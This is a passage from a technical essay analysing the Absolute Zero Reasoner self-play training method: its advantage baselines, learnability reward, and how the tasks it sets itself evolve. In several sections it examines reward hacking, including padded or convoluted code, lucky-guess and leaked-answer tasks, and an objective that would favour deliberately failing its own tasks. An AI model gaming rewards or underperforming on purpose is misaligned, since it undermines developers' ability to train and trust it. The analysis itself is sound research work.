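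The small size of each update still limits the drift. The learning rate, which scales how far the parameters move, stays at 10⁻⁶ throughout training. AZR uses the AdamW optimiser, which typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate in one step, so the total movement over 500 steps would be at most roughly 0.0005. Zhao and colleagues used the same settings for every model they trained.

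Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, measured how many parameters had changed by the end of training. AZR training left about 45.7% of the parameters in the 7-billion-parameter coder model exactly as they were. Ordinary RLVR left a larger share unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left a smaller one. These shares are only a rough guide to how far a model has drifted, because a small change to certain parameters can alter its behaviour a great deal.

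The update trains both roles at once, which may make the model's output lose variety faster. Chae and colleagues also used the AZR code to train a 3-billion-parameter model with and without updates for the proposer role. They tracked the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. A model with low entropy writes nearly the same thing each time and explores less. Entropy fell faster when both roles were updated, even though AZR's settings include a small bonus for keeping it high. Chae and colleagues think this is probably because training two roles doubles the "optimization pressure".

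In the script, switching off the proposer's training halves the number of responses in each update but doesn't change the number of updates per step. If the extra pressure is real, it must come from what the model learns from the proposer's responses rather than from more updates.

### Task-Relative REINFORCE++

The remaining step is to calculate the advantage, and Zhao and colleagues changed how this is done. An advantage compares a response's reward with a baseline, so it depends on which responses the baseline includes. *Lecture 4* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on reinforcement learning for language models, gives code for the simplest version, which subtracts the whole batch's average reward from each reward. REINFORCE++, the method that AZR adapts, does the same and then divides by the batch's standard deviation.

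A batch in AZR is a mixture, however. It contains proposals and answers for each of three task types, and some of these six groups have much higher rewards than others. Zhao and colleagues therefore calculate a separate mean μ and standard deviation σ for each group:

A = (r − μ_task,role) / σ_task,role

They call this Task-Relative REINFORCE++, or TRR++. Each baseline comes from the 64 responses with the same role and task type.

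Suppose a right answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong but well-formatted answer has −0.5. If the solver gets 80% of deduction tasks right, the mean reward for deduction answers is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.7. The two possible rewards are 1.5 apart, so the standard deviation is 1.5 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.6. A right answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.7) / 0.6 = +0.5, and a wrong one has (−0.5 − 0.7) / 0.6 = −2.0. For a solver that gets only 20% of induction tasks right, the numbers are reversed:

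| Baseline | Mean | Standard deviation | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction only, 80% right | 0.7 | 0.6 | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| Induction only, 20% right | −0.2 | 0.6 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Both types pooled equally | 0.25 | 0.75 | +1.0 | −1.0 |

With separate baselines, a right answer counts four times as much in induction, where right answers are rare, as in deduction, where they are common, whereas with a pooled baseline it counts the same in both. The pooled baseline also gives deduction answers an average advantage of +0.6 and induction answers an average of −0.6. In any one batch, training would raise the probability of most deduction answers and lower that of most induction answers, largely because deduction is easier.

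It is tempting to conclude that a pooled baseline would teach the model to prefer deduction, but the effect is subtler. The model doesn't choose which type it answers. And subtracting a constant from every reward for a task leaves the average direction of training unchanged. The probabilities π(y) of all possible responses y must add up to 1, so

Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = 0

where ∇ stands for the change with respect to the model's parameters. In words, an equal push on every response cancels out over enough samples. The standard deviations don't alter the balance between the two types in this example either, because with separate baselines both are 0.6. On average, then, the two methods would move the model in the same direction. They differ in noise. A batch has only 64 answers per type, too few for the unwanted pushes to cancel well, and separate baselines remove most of them at the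 source.

The size of the penalty for a wrong answer turns out not to matter here. If a share *s* of the answers in a group are right and the rest are wrong, the advantages are

√((1 − s) / s) for a right answer and −√(s / (1 − s)) for a wrong one

whatever the two rewards are, as long as the right answer's is higher. The −0.5 makes a difference only when the group also contains badly formatted answers, which score −1.

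Standardising each group also determines how much weight each role has. The general formula for Absolute Zero adds the proposer's reward to the solver's reward times a coefficient λ, which a developer can adjust. The published settings for AZR don't include a value for λ. With TRR++ it would be largely redundant, because multiplying every proposer reward by ten would also multiply the mean and standard deviation by ten, leaving the advantages unchanged. Each role contributes 192 responses on the same scale, so neither can dominate simply by having larger rewards.

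The same formula can give too much weight to rare results. If the solver gets 63 of 64 deduction tasks right, the one wrong answer has an advantage of about −7.9, which pushes the model strongly away from that answer. This would be harmful if the answer was reasonable and the recorded output was wrong, as could happen with a program whose result depends on the order of a set.

GRPO, the procedure used to train DeepSeek-R1, computes a separate baseline for each question, so a right answer has a larger advantage on a hard task than on an easy one. TRR++ can't adjust for difficulty within a task type, so a right answer to the hardest deduction task in the batch has the same advantage as a right answer to the easiest.

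| Method | Baseline comes from | Baselines per step in AZR |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | all 384 responses | 1 |
| TRR++ | 64 responses with the same role and task type | 6 |
| GRPO | several responses to the same prompt | one per prompt |

AZR could not switch to GRPO without other changes. GRPO compares each reward with the mean reward for the same prompt, and AZR trains on only one response per prompt, so every advantage would be zero. To use GRPO, the proposer would have to write several proposals from the same six examples, and the solver would have to train on several answers to each task. A batch of the same size would then contain fewer different tasks.

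The solver, though, could use a per-question baseline without any extra generation, because the model has already written eight trial answers to each new task. The update would be larger. Zhao and colleagues do not discuss this option. They also do not publish a test of TRR++ against REINFORCE++ or GRPO, so the case for six baselines rests on the argument about noise, and readers cannot tell from the results how much of AZR's improvement depends on using them.

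## How does the reward keep proposed tasks learnable?

A solver's answer is right or wrong, which makes it simple to reward. It is harder to decide what to reward in a proposed task. *Absolute Zero* starts from a general objective, a single quantity that training should make as large as possible:

J(θ) = E_z [ E_τ [ r_propose(τ, π_θ) + λ E_y [ r_solve(y, y*) ] ] ]

Each E is an average. The outer one runs over z, the material in the proposer's prompt. In AZR, this is the task type and a sample from the buffers. The next runs over τ, the model's proposals. The executor turns each valid proposal into a question with a correct answer y*, and the innermost average runs over y, the solver's answers to that question. The parameters θ define the policy π_θ, which is both proposer and solver, and λ weights the solver's reward.

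Zhao and colleagues describe the learnability reward, r_propose, as the model's expected improvement after training on a proposed task. Measuring this directly is impractical because the system would have to train a separate copy of the model on each proposed task and test the copy before and after. If the update raised the solve rate on similar tasks from 50% to 51%, telling that gain apart from chance would take roughly 20,000 attempts before the update and another 20,000 after it, and each step has up to 192 proposals.

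AZR uses a much cheaper stand-in. The reward depends only on s, the solve rate over the eight trial attempts:

r_propose = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1
r_propose = 1 − s otherwise

| Correct attempts out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's reward | 0 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |

Nothing in this formula measures improvement. It measures how hard the task is for the model as it stands.

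Difficulty does put a limit on learning, though. Let q be the probability that one attempt at the task succeeds, and let c(y) be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The direction in which training can raise q is

∇q = the average of c(y) ∇log π(y)

The average of ∇log π(y) is zero, for the same reason that a constant baseline has no average effect. This expression is therefore the covariance between correctness and ∇log π(y), which measures how much they vary together. A covariance cannot be larger than the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of c is √(q(1 − q)). This factor is zero when the solver always fails or always succeeds, and largest at q = 0.5. That is a good reason to give no reward at the two extremes. Between them, the argument gives only an upper limit on progress on the task itself. The solver can still learn nothing from a task of middling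 difficulty, or nothing that carries over to other tasks.

### Which tasks earn the most

The top reward in the table, 0.875, goes to a task that the solver failed seven times out of eight, while a task it solved half the time gets only 0.5. This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who write that the highest rewards go to tasks "of moderate difficulty, where the solver occasionally succeeds".

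Accounting for chance in the solver's eight attempts resolves most of the contradiction. A task that the solver rarely gets right will often produce no correct attempts, and then its reward is zero. Training responds to the average reward for each kind of proposal. The averages below are calculated from the reward formula, not measured during AZR's training.

Suppose each of n attempts succeeds with probability q, independently of the others. Independence is a safe assumption here, because the attempts are separate random samples from the same unchanged model. The solve rate s then averages q, so 1 − s averages 1 − q. When every attempt succeeds, 1 − s is already zero. The only correction is for the case where every attempt fails. There 1 − s would be 1, but the actual reward is 0, and this happens with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Therefore

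expected reward = (1 − q) − (1 − q)ⁿ

With n = 8, this gives:

| True chance of solving the task, q | Chance that all 8 attempts fail | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 0.07 |
| 5% | 66% | 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 34% | 0.53 |
| 26% | 9% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.50 |
| 75% | almost 0 | 0.25 |
| 95% | almost 0 | 0.05 |

The expected reward is highest when n(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ = 1, where n is the number of attempts and q is the solver's true success rate. For eight attempts, this gives q ≈ 0.26. A task with a true success rate of one in eight gets an average reward of 0.53, well below the 0.875 given when exactly one of the eight attempts succeeds. "Occasionally succeeds" is therefore a fair description of the tasks with the highest expected reward, though a success rate of about one in four makes them somewhat harder than moderate.

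The position of the peak depends on how many attempts the solver makes:

| Attempts per task | Best-paid chance of success | Average reward there |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 37% | 0.47 |
| 8 | 26% | 0.65 |
| 16 | 17% | 0.78 |
| 64 | 6% | 0.92 |

More attempts per task give a better estimate of the solve rate, but they also make the reward favour harder tasks. With unlimited attempts, the proposer would get the highest reward for tasks that the solver almost never gets right.

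A single reward is weak evidence about a task because it depends heavily on luck. A task with a 5% chance of success receives no reward about two times out of three, but 28% of the time it gets exactly one correct attempt and receives the maximum of 0.875. Over a full run, the model writes up to 32,000 proposals of each type, so luck should largely even out for any habit that many proposals share.

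### Penalties for malformed responses

Either role must give a usable response to earn its main reward. AZR uses DeepSeek-R1's layout, which puts the reasoning in one marked section and the final answer in another. A solver's answer scores 1 if it is right, −0.5 if it is wrong but follows the layout, and −1 if it breaks the layout.

A proposal counts as correctly formatted only if it has the right layout and its task passes validation. A task that fails validation scores −1, the same as a response the software cannot read.

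Because an invalid program scores −1, proposing hard tasks can earn less than proposing easy ones. Suppose 60% of a proposer's hard programs are valid, and the valid ones earn the best possible average of 0.65. The overall average is 0.6 × 0.65 − 0.4 = −0.01. If the proposer instead writes easy tasks that the solver gets right nine times in ten, each valid task earns 0.10 on average. With 95% of them valid, the overall average is 0.95 × 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.045. The hard programs would earn more than this only if more than about 63% of them were valid.

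The published scoring rule is unclear about valid tasks that the solver always or never gets right. The learnability formula gives them zero, but the general rule gives −0.5 to any response that is "wrong but well-formatted", and such a task could count as wrong. Wingard's reproduction gives them zero. Zhao and colleagues write that the proposer is "also penalized for generating unsolvable tasks", which might refer to the −0.5 or just to the missing reward.

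Scoring useless tasks at −0.5 would shift the target modestly, moving the peak of the average reward from a 26% chance of success to 30%. The average reward would also turn negative for tasks with a chance of success below about 6% or above about 86%, so the proposer would do worse with a very easy task than the main formula suggests.

It matters more early in training, when many proposals are invalid. Take a group of 64 proposals in which 32 are invalid, 16 are valid but useless, and 16 earn 0.5. Standardising the rewards within the group, as TRR++ does, gives these advantages:

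| Proposal | If useless tasks score 0 | If useless tasks score −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | −0.96 | −0.82 |
| Valid but useless | +0.58 | 0 |
| Valid, reward of 0.5 | +1.35 | +1.63 |

If useless tasks score zero, training reinforces them, because they still score higher than the invalid half of the group. Once every proposal is valid and half are useless, the useless ones have an advantage of −1 under both versions of the rule. The proposer therefore first learns mainly to write programs that run, and training pushes it more strongly towards the right difficulty as failures become rarer. Wingard's proposer, whose reward never rose above about zero, seems to have reached only the first stage.

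### Why the two roles are only partly opponents

The solver makes eight attempts at each task. If at least one succeeds, the proposer's reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed. The solver's share and the proposer's reward then add up to 1, so whatever one role gains, the other loses. If all eight attempts fail, both roles get nothing.

If the reward were 1 − s in every case, the proposer's best abduction task would be a program that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody could work backwards from the output. Such a program isn't very hard to write, and the solver would learn nothing from it. Under the actual rule it earns zero, so the proposer does better with a task the solver sometimes solves.

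AZR's proposer earns nothing when the solver fails every attempt, which also separates AZR from the asymmetric self-play of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, cited by Zhao and colleagues as using a similar type of reward. In that earlier work Alice, who set the tasks, could earn the most when Bob, who attempted them, failed completely. AZR's solver learns by strengthening attempts that work, so a task it always fails gives it nothing to strengthen, even if the task has an answer.

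When Zhao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter base model, they found that when one role's reward was higher, the other's was often lower, a pattern they call "mildly adversarial". They add that the penalty for unsolvable tasks encourages cooperation overall. The opposing rewards are weaker evidence of rivalry than they sound, because the reward formulas nearly guarantee them. A batch of easier tasks raises the solver's average reward and lowers the proposer's, even if neither role is responding to the other.

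One model playing both roles raises a stranger possibility. The learnability reward depends on how well the model solves, so the general objective can increase if the model solves *worse*. Suppose λ is 0.5. For a task with success probability q, the two terms of the objective add up to

(1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸ + 0.5q

With λ = 0.5, the total is 0.5 for a perfect solver but 0.79 at q ≈ 0.33. Taken literally, the objective would then favour a model that deliberately fails two attempts out of three so that its own tasks look usefully hard. With λ = 1, the total is 1 − (1 − q)⁸, which rises until q = 1 but already reaches 0.996 at q = 0.5, leaving very little incentive to improve further.

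AZR avoids the problem by scoring each response only for its own role, a protection that the objective as written does not provide. A wrong answer in the solve phase gets −0.5, even if it might have raised the proposer's reward. The trial answers used to measure difficulty are probably left out of the update, so training has no direct way to reinforce deliberate failure there.

### A test with a 50% target

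If the upper limit on learning is highest at a solve rate of one half, it seems natural to have the proposer aim for tasks that are solved half the time. Chae and colleagues tried this in an October 2025 study, also presented at NeurIPS 2025, using AZR's published code. Limited computing power kept them to two base models, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder.

For this test they replaced the learnability reward with

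r_propose = 1 − 2|s − 0.5|

which is still zero when the solver always fails or always succeeds, but reaches its maximum of 1 at four correct attempts out of eight. Averaging over the luck of eight attempts, as before, gives this comparison:

| True chance of success | Average reward in AZR | Average reward with the 50% target |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.73 |
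| 75% | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The new reward did not help. Final accuracy on the validation problems fell by 2%, and the model's entropy followed almost the same course as before. Chae and colleagues conclude that adjusting the reward is not enough, and that other parts of AZR account for more of its gains. R-Zero, a similar self-play method by Huang and colleagues, uses the 50% target successfully, but Chae and colleagues suggest that its gains come from other parts of that system.

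Reinforcement learning runs can differ by 2% through chance alone, so the test is poor evidence that AZR's original reward is better. Such a small difference is reasonable evidence that the exact target does not matter much, at least for models of this size.

The arithmetic gives some reason to expect that. At a 26% chance of success, the factor √(q(1 − q)) is already 88% of its maximum, so moving to 50% adds little. The two rewards also favour the same change in difficulty for most tasks. Above a 50% chance of success, both are higher for harder tasks, and below 26%, both are higher for easier ones. Only between 26% and 50% does one increase with difficulty while the other decreases. If most of the proposed tasks had a chance of success above 50%, the rewards would have pushed the proposer towards harder tasks in a similar way in both runs.

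The usual argument for a 50% target also comes from GRPO. AZR does not use GRPO's per-question baselines, so results from GRPO may not carry over exactly. For the same reason, a test inside AZR cannot settle how much the 50% target contributes to R-Zero. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold for other self-play systems or larger models, but they expect them to be broadly informative because most recent systems have a similar structure.

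### Extra rewards for complexity and variety

The learnability reward does not depend on novelty, so the proposer can keep earning it for near-copies of one task until the solver masters them. Zhao and colleagues tried several additions that might have helped.

Some versions of the proposer's reward favored complicated code, using standard software engineering measures such as the Halstead measure, which is based on counts of a program's operators and operands. Others favored variety. One gave the proposer a higher reward when its program needed many edits to match the example programs in its prompt. Another kept a record of the input-output pairs the solver had already dealt with and gave each pair a reward of 1 − p, where p was that pair's share of the record, so rarer pairs got higher rewards.

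None of this proved particularly useful. Zhao and colleagues saw no significant difference in performance from either reward for variety. Variety may still be important, since the programs became more complex and more varied during training without any explicit reward, so a bonus may have added little.

The researchers also tested four ways of combining the extra rewards with the main one. They either summed or multiplied the extras together, then either added the result to the main reward or multiplied the two. Simple addition gave the most stable runs, which they suggest may be because it has less variance. In principle, though, addition weakens the original safeguard against unsolvable tasks. Suppose an impossible task earns zero for learnability and a complexity bonus of 0.6, while a well-judged task earns 0.5 for learnability and a bonus of 0.05. With addition, the impossible task scores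 0.6 and the well-judged one 0.55. Multiplying the learnability reward by the bonuses would keep the impossible task at zero.

### Tasks that earn a reward but teach little

A solve rate of 25% can come about in several ways, and the formula treats them all alike.

Lucky guesses can also earn the proposer a reward for a task the solver cannot work out. Suppose a program carries out a calculation that the solver cannot follow and returns the remainder after dividing by four. If the four possible answers, 0, 1, 2 and 3, are equally likely, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and the proposer earns 0.65 on average, almost exactly the highest average possible. A true-or-false question that the solver cannot work out earns 0.50 on average. The solver also gets full reward for each lucky guess, and training then reinforces the reasoning that came before it, even if that reasoning was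 bad.

Training on a task where success is unrelated to the reasoning may be more wasteful than harmful. The covariance behind ∇q is then zero, so the updates from lucky and unlucky guesses cancel over enough samples. The formula still rates such a task as one of the best available.

Leaked answers, such as a global variable that gives the solution away, are harder to judge. If the solver always spots the leak, the proposer earns nothing, because the reward is zero when all eight attempts are correct. But if the solver would otherwise fail a task every time, adding a clue that it notices in one attempt out of four raises the reward from zero to nearly the maximum. The solver is then practising finding clues, which may or may not help it reason about programs.

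Zhao and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop in performance when they stripped global variables from new proposals. The proposer earned its reward for the stripped program, which differed slightly from the one it had written, and this mismatch may have made the reward harder to learn from. The solver may also benefit from seeing the answer in a problem, if it still reasons towards it. They compare this to STaR, an earlier method in which a model practises by writing out reasoning towards an answer it already has. The second explanation is plausible for some tasks, but the solve rate does not distinguish a solver that reasons from one that copies the answer.

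A more basic weakness is that the formula rewards a level of difficulty, while the stated aim is improvement. Two families of tasks might both start with a 26% chance of success. The first involves an idea the solver can learn, and after a few hundred steps it succeeds 90% of the time. The second involves long multiplications in which the solver keeps making slips, and its success rate stays at 26%. The average reward for the first family falls from 0.65 to 0.10, while the second still earns 0.65 at the end of training. The proposer is right to drop the first family once the solver has learned it, but it has a strong incentive to keep setting the second, from which the solver learns nothing.

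Zhao and colleagues do not report how many of AZR's tasks were like this, but their system stores the information needed to find out. If the model made eight new attempts at a task from a hundred steps earlier, the results would show whether it had improved at that task. Repeating this with a sample of old tasks would show which kinds the model gets better at with practice and which stay hard.

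## What tasks does the model set itself, and do they get harder?

Most of the tasks that AZR sets itself look like exercises from a first course in algorithms. Zhao and colleagues mention string manipulation, practical calculations such as the area of a triangle, and dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones. The tasks they show in detail include these:

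| What the program does | Task type in the example |
|---|---|
| Finds two running totals of a list that differ by a target amount | abduction |
| "Rebuilds" a matrix from a jumbled list | abduction |
| Finds the longest stretch of a list with at most k different values | deduction |
| Finds pairs of numbers with a given product | deduction |
| Replaces each number from 0 to 4 with another and adds up the results | induction |
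| Sorts a list, multiplies the items by falling weights and adds them up | induction |

The triangle program uses Heron's formula, which gives the area of a triangle with sides a, b and c:

s = (a + b + c) / 2,  area = √(s(s − a)(s − b)(s − c))

As a deduction task, this is plain arithmetic. Given sides of 3, 4 and 5, the model must work out that the area is 6. In abduction, it is given the area and must find sides that produce it. Sides of 5, 5 and 6 and sides of 5, 5 and 8 both give an area of 12, so the executor would accept either.

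In the program for the longest stretch, the list holds whole numbers, but the variables have names like `char_freq` and `end_char`. The same exercise with the characters of a string is a common job-interview question, so the model probably adapted a version from its pretraining data.

A full run produces up to 96,000 proposals, and the researchers selected the few that were printed, so these examples show what the model can write more than what it usually writes. People wrote the Sudoku and the sum-and-product puzzle, so neither is an example of the model's proposals.

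### Two proposals up close

Zhao and colleagues describe the running-totals program as a search for a sub-array, a run of neighbouring items, with a given sum. The usual method records the running total after each item, because the difference between two totals is the sum of the items between them. It also records a starting total of 0, so that it can find runs that begin with the first item. Judging by the solver's trace, the model's program leaves out the 0. Given [1, 2] and a target of 1, it finds nothing, although the first item alone has the right sum. When it finds a match, it returns the running total from before the run starts instead of the run itself.

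These would be bugs in a programming course, but they do no harm in AZR, because the right answer is whatever the program returns. They may even improve the task, since a solver that recognises the exercise and doesn't read the code can get it wrong. The solver had to find an input that returns 1. It first tried [1, 2] with a target of 1, which fails. A target of 2 would have worked, as would any other list that starts with 1 if the target is its second item. The solver missed this pattern and found its answer by trying more examples.

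The matrix program is longer and better shows how a proposal can go wrong. The model's plan described a task in which the solver must work out both the dimensions and the values of a matrix. The model then wrote a program with four stages.

1. It calculates the side of the matrix from the number of items in the list, n. For n = 20, the square root is about 4.47, which it rounds down to 4. It adds 1 because 20 is more than 4², then subtracts 1 because 20 is less than 5². These two adjustments always cancel, and neither applies if n is a perfect square, so they never change the result.
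2. It fills the columns of a 4-by-4 matrix, going down the first, up the second, and so on. In row j and column i, counting from 0, it writes 4j + i + t on the way down and 4j + n − i − t − 1 on the way up, where t is the number of cells already filled. The items in the list play no part.
3. It reads the matrix out row by row.
4. A comment announces a final transformation, perhaps based on factorials or prime numbers. The next comment adds that "for demonstration" the numbers stay as they are.

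The output is a list of sixteen numbers that begins 0, 11, 10, 1. A solver can tell from its length that the side is 4, so n must be between 16 and 24. The second number is in row 0 of column 1, which the program fills after seven other cells, so it equals n − 1 − 7 − 1, or n − 9. Although the program has some forty lines of code and comments, the task reduces to solving n − 9 = 11. That makes n 20, and a list of twenty zeros gets full marks.

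### How far the prompts steer the choice

The model doesn't choose its subjects freely, because people wrote the proposer's prompts. Those for deduction and abduction are detailed. They present the task as an "I.Q. test" and require a program that keeps track of changing values "across multiple data transformations", so that the solver needs many steps of reasoning. They also suggest data structures (trees, heaps, stacks, queues and graphs) and techniques (recursion, dynamic programming, divide and conquer, greedy methods and backtracking) that an algorithms textbook would typically cover.

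The prompts also forbid programs that read files, use a network, print or rely on anything outside themselves, which limits the model to self-contained calculations. Before writing code, the model must plan how to make the program challenging, creative and different from the examples.

The induction prompt starts from an existing program, so it focuses on the inputs and message, which together should be challenging for the solver "but not impossible". The deduction and abduction prompts set no such upper limit, so only the learnability reward discourages impossible tasks of those types.

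The model's proposals repeat wording from its prompts. One printed plan for a deduction task lists at least one input parameter, determinism, and "state tracking across multiple data transformations", all taken from the instructions, but gives no hint of what the program will do. The phrase "deep algorithmic reasoning" in the matrix plan also comes from the prompt. The model's description of a task as difficult is therefore very weak evidence that it is. The Llama version even planned an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" function, in the passage that Zhao and colleagues call its "uh-oh moment".

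The prompts don't fully explain the model's choice of tasks. The programs in the table above use loops, lists and dictionaries but no trees, heaps or recursion, so the model takes up only some of the prompts' suggestions. The instructions also stay the same for the whole run, so they can't by themselves explain a change in the tasks between step 1 and step 500. The group does not report a run with a plainer prompt, so it is hard to say how much of the choice is the model's own.

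### Four measures that rose during training

To see how the tasks changed, Zhao and colleagues tracked two measures of complexity and two of diversity while training the 7-billion-parameter base model.

- **ComplexiPy** is a software package that calculates cognitive complexity, a score meant to reflect how hard code is for a person to follow. Each loop or if-statement adds 1, plus another 1 for every loop or if-statement it sits inside. An if-statement inside two nested loops therefore adds 3, and the whole arrangement scores 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.
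- **The Halstead measures** come from counting operators, such as + and ×, and operands, such as variables and constants. One of them, volume, is N log₂ η, where N is the total number of operators and operands and η is the number of different ones. The expression `x * x + 1` has two operators and three operands, four of them different, so its volume is 5 × log₂ 4 = 10. Zhao and colleagues don't specify which Halstead measure they plotted.
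- **Syntax-tree edit distance** compares a new program with the examples in its prompt. Python can represent any program as a tree, with a node for each operation, variable and so on. The distance is the number of nodes to add, remove or change to turn one tree into the other, averaged over the examples.
- **Answer diversity** scores rare answers higher, with the same 1 − p formula as one of the variety bonuses. If True makes up 20% of the recorded answers, another True scores 0.8. An answer that appears once in 10,000 scores 0.9999.

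All four rose during training, although none was part of the reward. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the proposer learned to write increasingly hard tasks from the learnability reward alone.

Longer programs can raise all four measures, so the measures are not fully independent. A longer program has more operators and usually more branches. Turning a tree of 20 nodes into one of 60 takes at least 40 additions, whatever the two programs do. The examples in the prompt come from the whole history of the run, so if programs are getting longer, a new one will tend to be longer than its examples and score as more different from them. Answer diversity also rises if longer programs return longer outputs, because a list of sixteen numbers is almost certain to be new, while True and False soon become common.

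The reward may not be the only cause of the rise in complexity. The proposer imitates its examples to some extent and is prompted to go beyond them. Each slightly more complicated program enters the buffer and becomes an example for later ones, so complexity could keep rising even without a reward for difficulty. Plotting the same measures for a run with an untrained proposer would separate the two explanations.

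### Why complicated code may need little reasoning

The printed tasks make it possible to compare cognitive complexity with the work the solver has to do. A hand count under the usual rules gives roughly these scores:

| Program | Cognitive complexity | What the solver has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Digit replacement (induction) | close to 0 | guess the form of the rule and solve five equations |
| Longest stretch (deduction) | 8 | trace a loop through seven items |
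| Matrix (abduction) | 16 | solve n − 9 = 11 |

The score puts these three tasks in almost the reverse of the order one would want, so a rising score doesn't guarantee deeper problems. Three hand-picked examples can't show that the score is useless in general, though, and a solver that misses the shortcut in the matrix task will have plenty of work to do.

Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that the proposer pads its programs. In an induction task, the solver writes its own version of a program the proposer wrote earlier, so the researchers could compare the complexity of two programs that do the same thing. The proposer's version scored 0.27 higher on average. They take this as a sign that the proposer often makes its code look more convoluted, while the solver tends to write more efficient code.

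The gap of 0.27 is small. An if-statement outside any loop adds 1 to the score, so the gap amounts to about one extra if-statement in every four programs. It could arise simply because many of the proposer's programs begin by checking for an empty list, which adds a point, and the solver can omit that check if none of the ten test inputs is empty.

Cognitive complexity also doesn't count padding that contains no branches. One program that the 14-billion-parameter coder model wrote as a solver adds up the odd numbers in a list and never uses the sum. It then reverses the order of the odd numbers before multiplying them, which can't change the product. Both steps increase the Halstead volume but not the cognitive complexity. So the solver doesn't always write the leaner version, though here it may have been following a message that described each step.

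Padding a program with extra steps can raise the proposer's reward because each step is another chance for the solver to make a mistake. Suppose the solver traces each step correctly with probability 0.99, and one mistake ruins the answer. It gets through 134 steps without a mistake about 26% of the time, which is the solve rate that gives the proposer the highest average reward. If practice raises the solver's accuracy to 0.995 per step, a program of about 269 steps brings the solve rate back to 26%. The proposer could therefore get the same reward throughout training by making its loops longer, without any new ideas. The solver would still practice a useful skill, following long calculations without error, but it is much narrower than what the prompts call for.

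*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues more generally that in self-play for software-engineering agents, a task-setter can earn its reward by making code unreadable on purpose, and a solver that can't understand the code learns nothing from the task. The paper suggests limiting how far self-play runs, so that the task-setter still produces varied challenges but doesn't perfect this strategy.

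*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a drift in long training runs. The models set and proved theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The proposer's reward depended on the solve rate, much as AZR's does. In the full system, a third copy of the model, called the Guide, also scored each theorem for clarity and for relevance to a problem the solver had not yet solved.

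When the researchers removed the Guide, the theorems became long and convoluted. The share with a conclusion of the form "A or B" rose to over 80%, whereas with the Guide it stayed near the level in the target problems. These theorems did not help the solver make progress on the target problems.

That experiment shows that a reward based on solve rate can produce ever more complicated tasks that teach the solver nothing useful. This may not have happened in AZR, which used Python programs rather than theorems and generated at most 960,000 responses, compared with 6.3 million generations in Bailey and colleagues' main run. They attribute their discovery of the problem partly to the length of their runs.

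### A test with the solver held fixed

The solve rate during training can't show whether the tasks are getting harder, because the solver is changing too. A steady 40% might mean that the tasks are getting harder as the solver improves, or that neither is changing.

Chae and colleagues avoided this problem by testing fixed models on questions from different stages of training. They sampled 800 deduction questions evenly across the stages. The trained model AZR-Coder-7B and its base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, each answered every question eight times. Questions from later stages had lower solve rates and drew longer answers. AZR-Coder-7B varied the length of its answers with difficulty more than the base model did, and kept them shorter on easy questions.

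This is better evidence than the complexity curves because it measures difficulty directly. Chae and colleagues plotted the results for every 25th step. If their run lasted the usual 500 steps, each point covers only about 40 questions and is fairly noisy, but the trend draws on all 800. It is reasonable to conclude that AZR's deduction tasks get harder. The study did not include abduction or induction, where difficulty could develop differently. For example, an induction task can become easier because its message reveals more.

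The later questions may be harder because their programs have longer loops, with more room for slips, or because they require a cleverer idea. Either explanation fits a falling solve rate and the longer answers. Comparing the kinds of mistakes the solver makes on a sample of early and late questions would help to tell the two apart.

Human raters have judged the difficulty of problems written by *OpenSIR* (2025), another self-play system, which trains on mathematics. They scored 50 problems from each of three stages of training on a scale from 1 to 5. The first problems were too hard, those from step 100 were easier, and those from step 200 were harder again. The researchers think the model first had to learn a suitable level and then raised it as the solver improved. AZR could go through a similar early phase, though its seeds come from imitating the identity function and probably start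 out easier.

### Harder tasks and more useful tasks

Even a task that is harder for good reasons may not be the best one to practise. *CompassPlay* (2026) tests this by changing only the proposer's reward in AZR's training setup. The new reward compares two directions in which training could move the model's parameters. One comes from the correct solution to the proposed task, and the other from the solutions to 32 reference problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems written by people. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Tasks that the solver always or never gets right still earn no such reward. Two tasks that the solver gets right 25% of the time can therefore earn very different amounts, depending on which skills they exercise.

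Starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the researchers trained three models with each reward for 200 steps and averaged the results late in training:

| Proposer's reward | Coding average | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|
| None, proposer role untrained (one run) | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| AZR's learnability reward | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Similarity to the reference problems | 58.4% | 50.4% |

The new reward beat AZR's by 1.5 percentage points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. The mathematics gain is less certain than the coding gain because the three runs with the new reward varied widely on mathematics, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so luck may account for part of it. AZR's reward did no better on mathematics than leaving the proposer role untrained, but the proposer was left untrained in only one run, which is too little to prove that the two are equal.

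The method needs 32 human problems with solutions, so it gives up some of Absolute Zero's independence from human data, but it gives the proposer a target. AZR's reward doesn't specify what the solver should become good at, so the proposer is rewarded as much for a series of increasingly hard list-processing exercises as for one that builds towards mathematics.

### Additions that did not help

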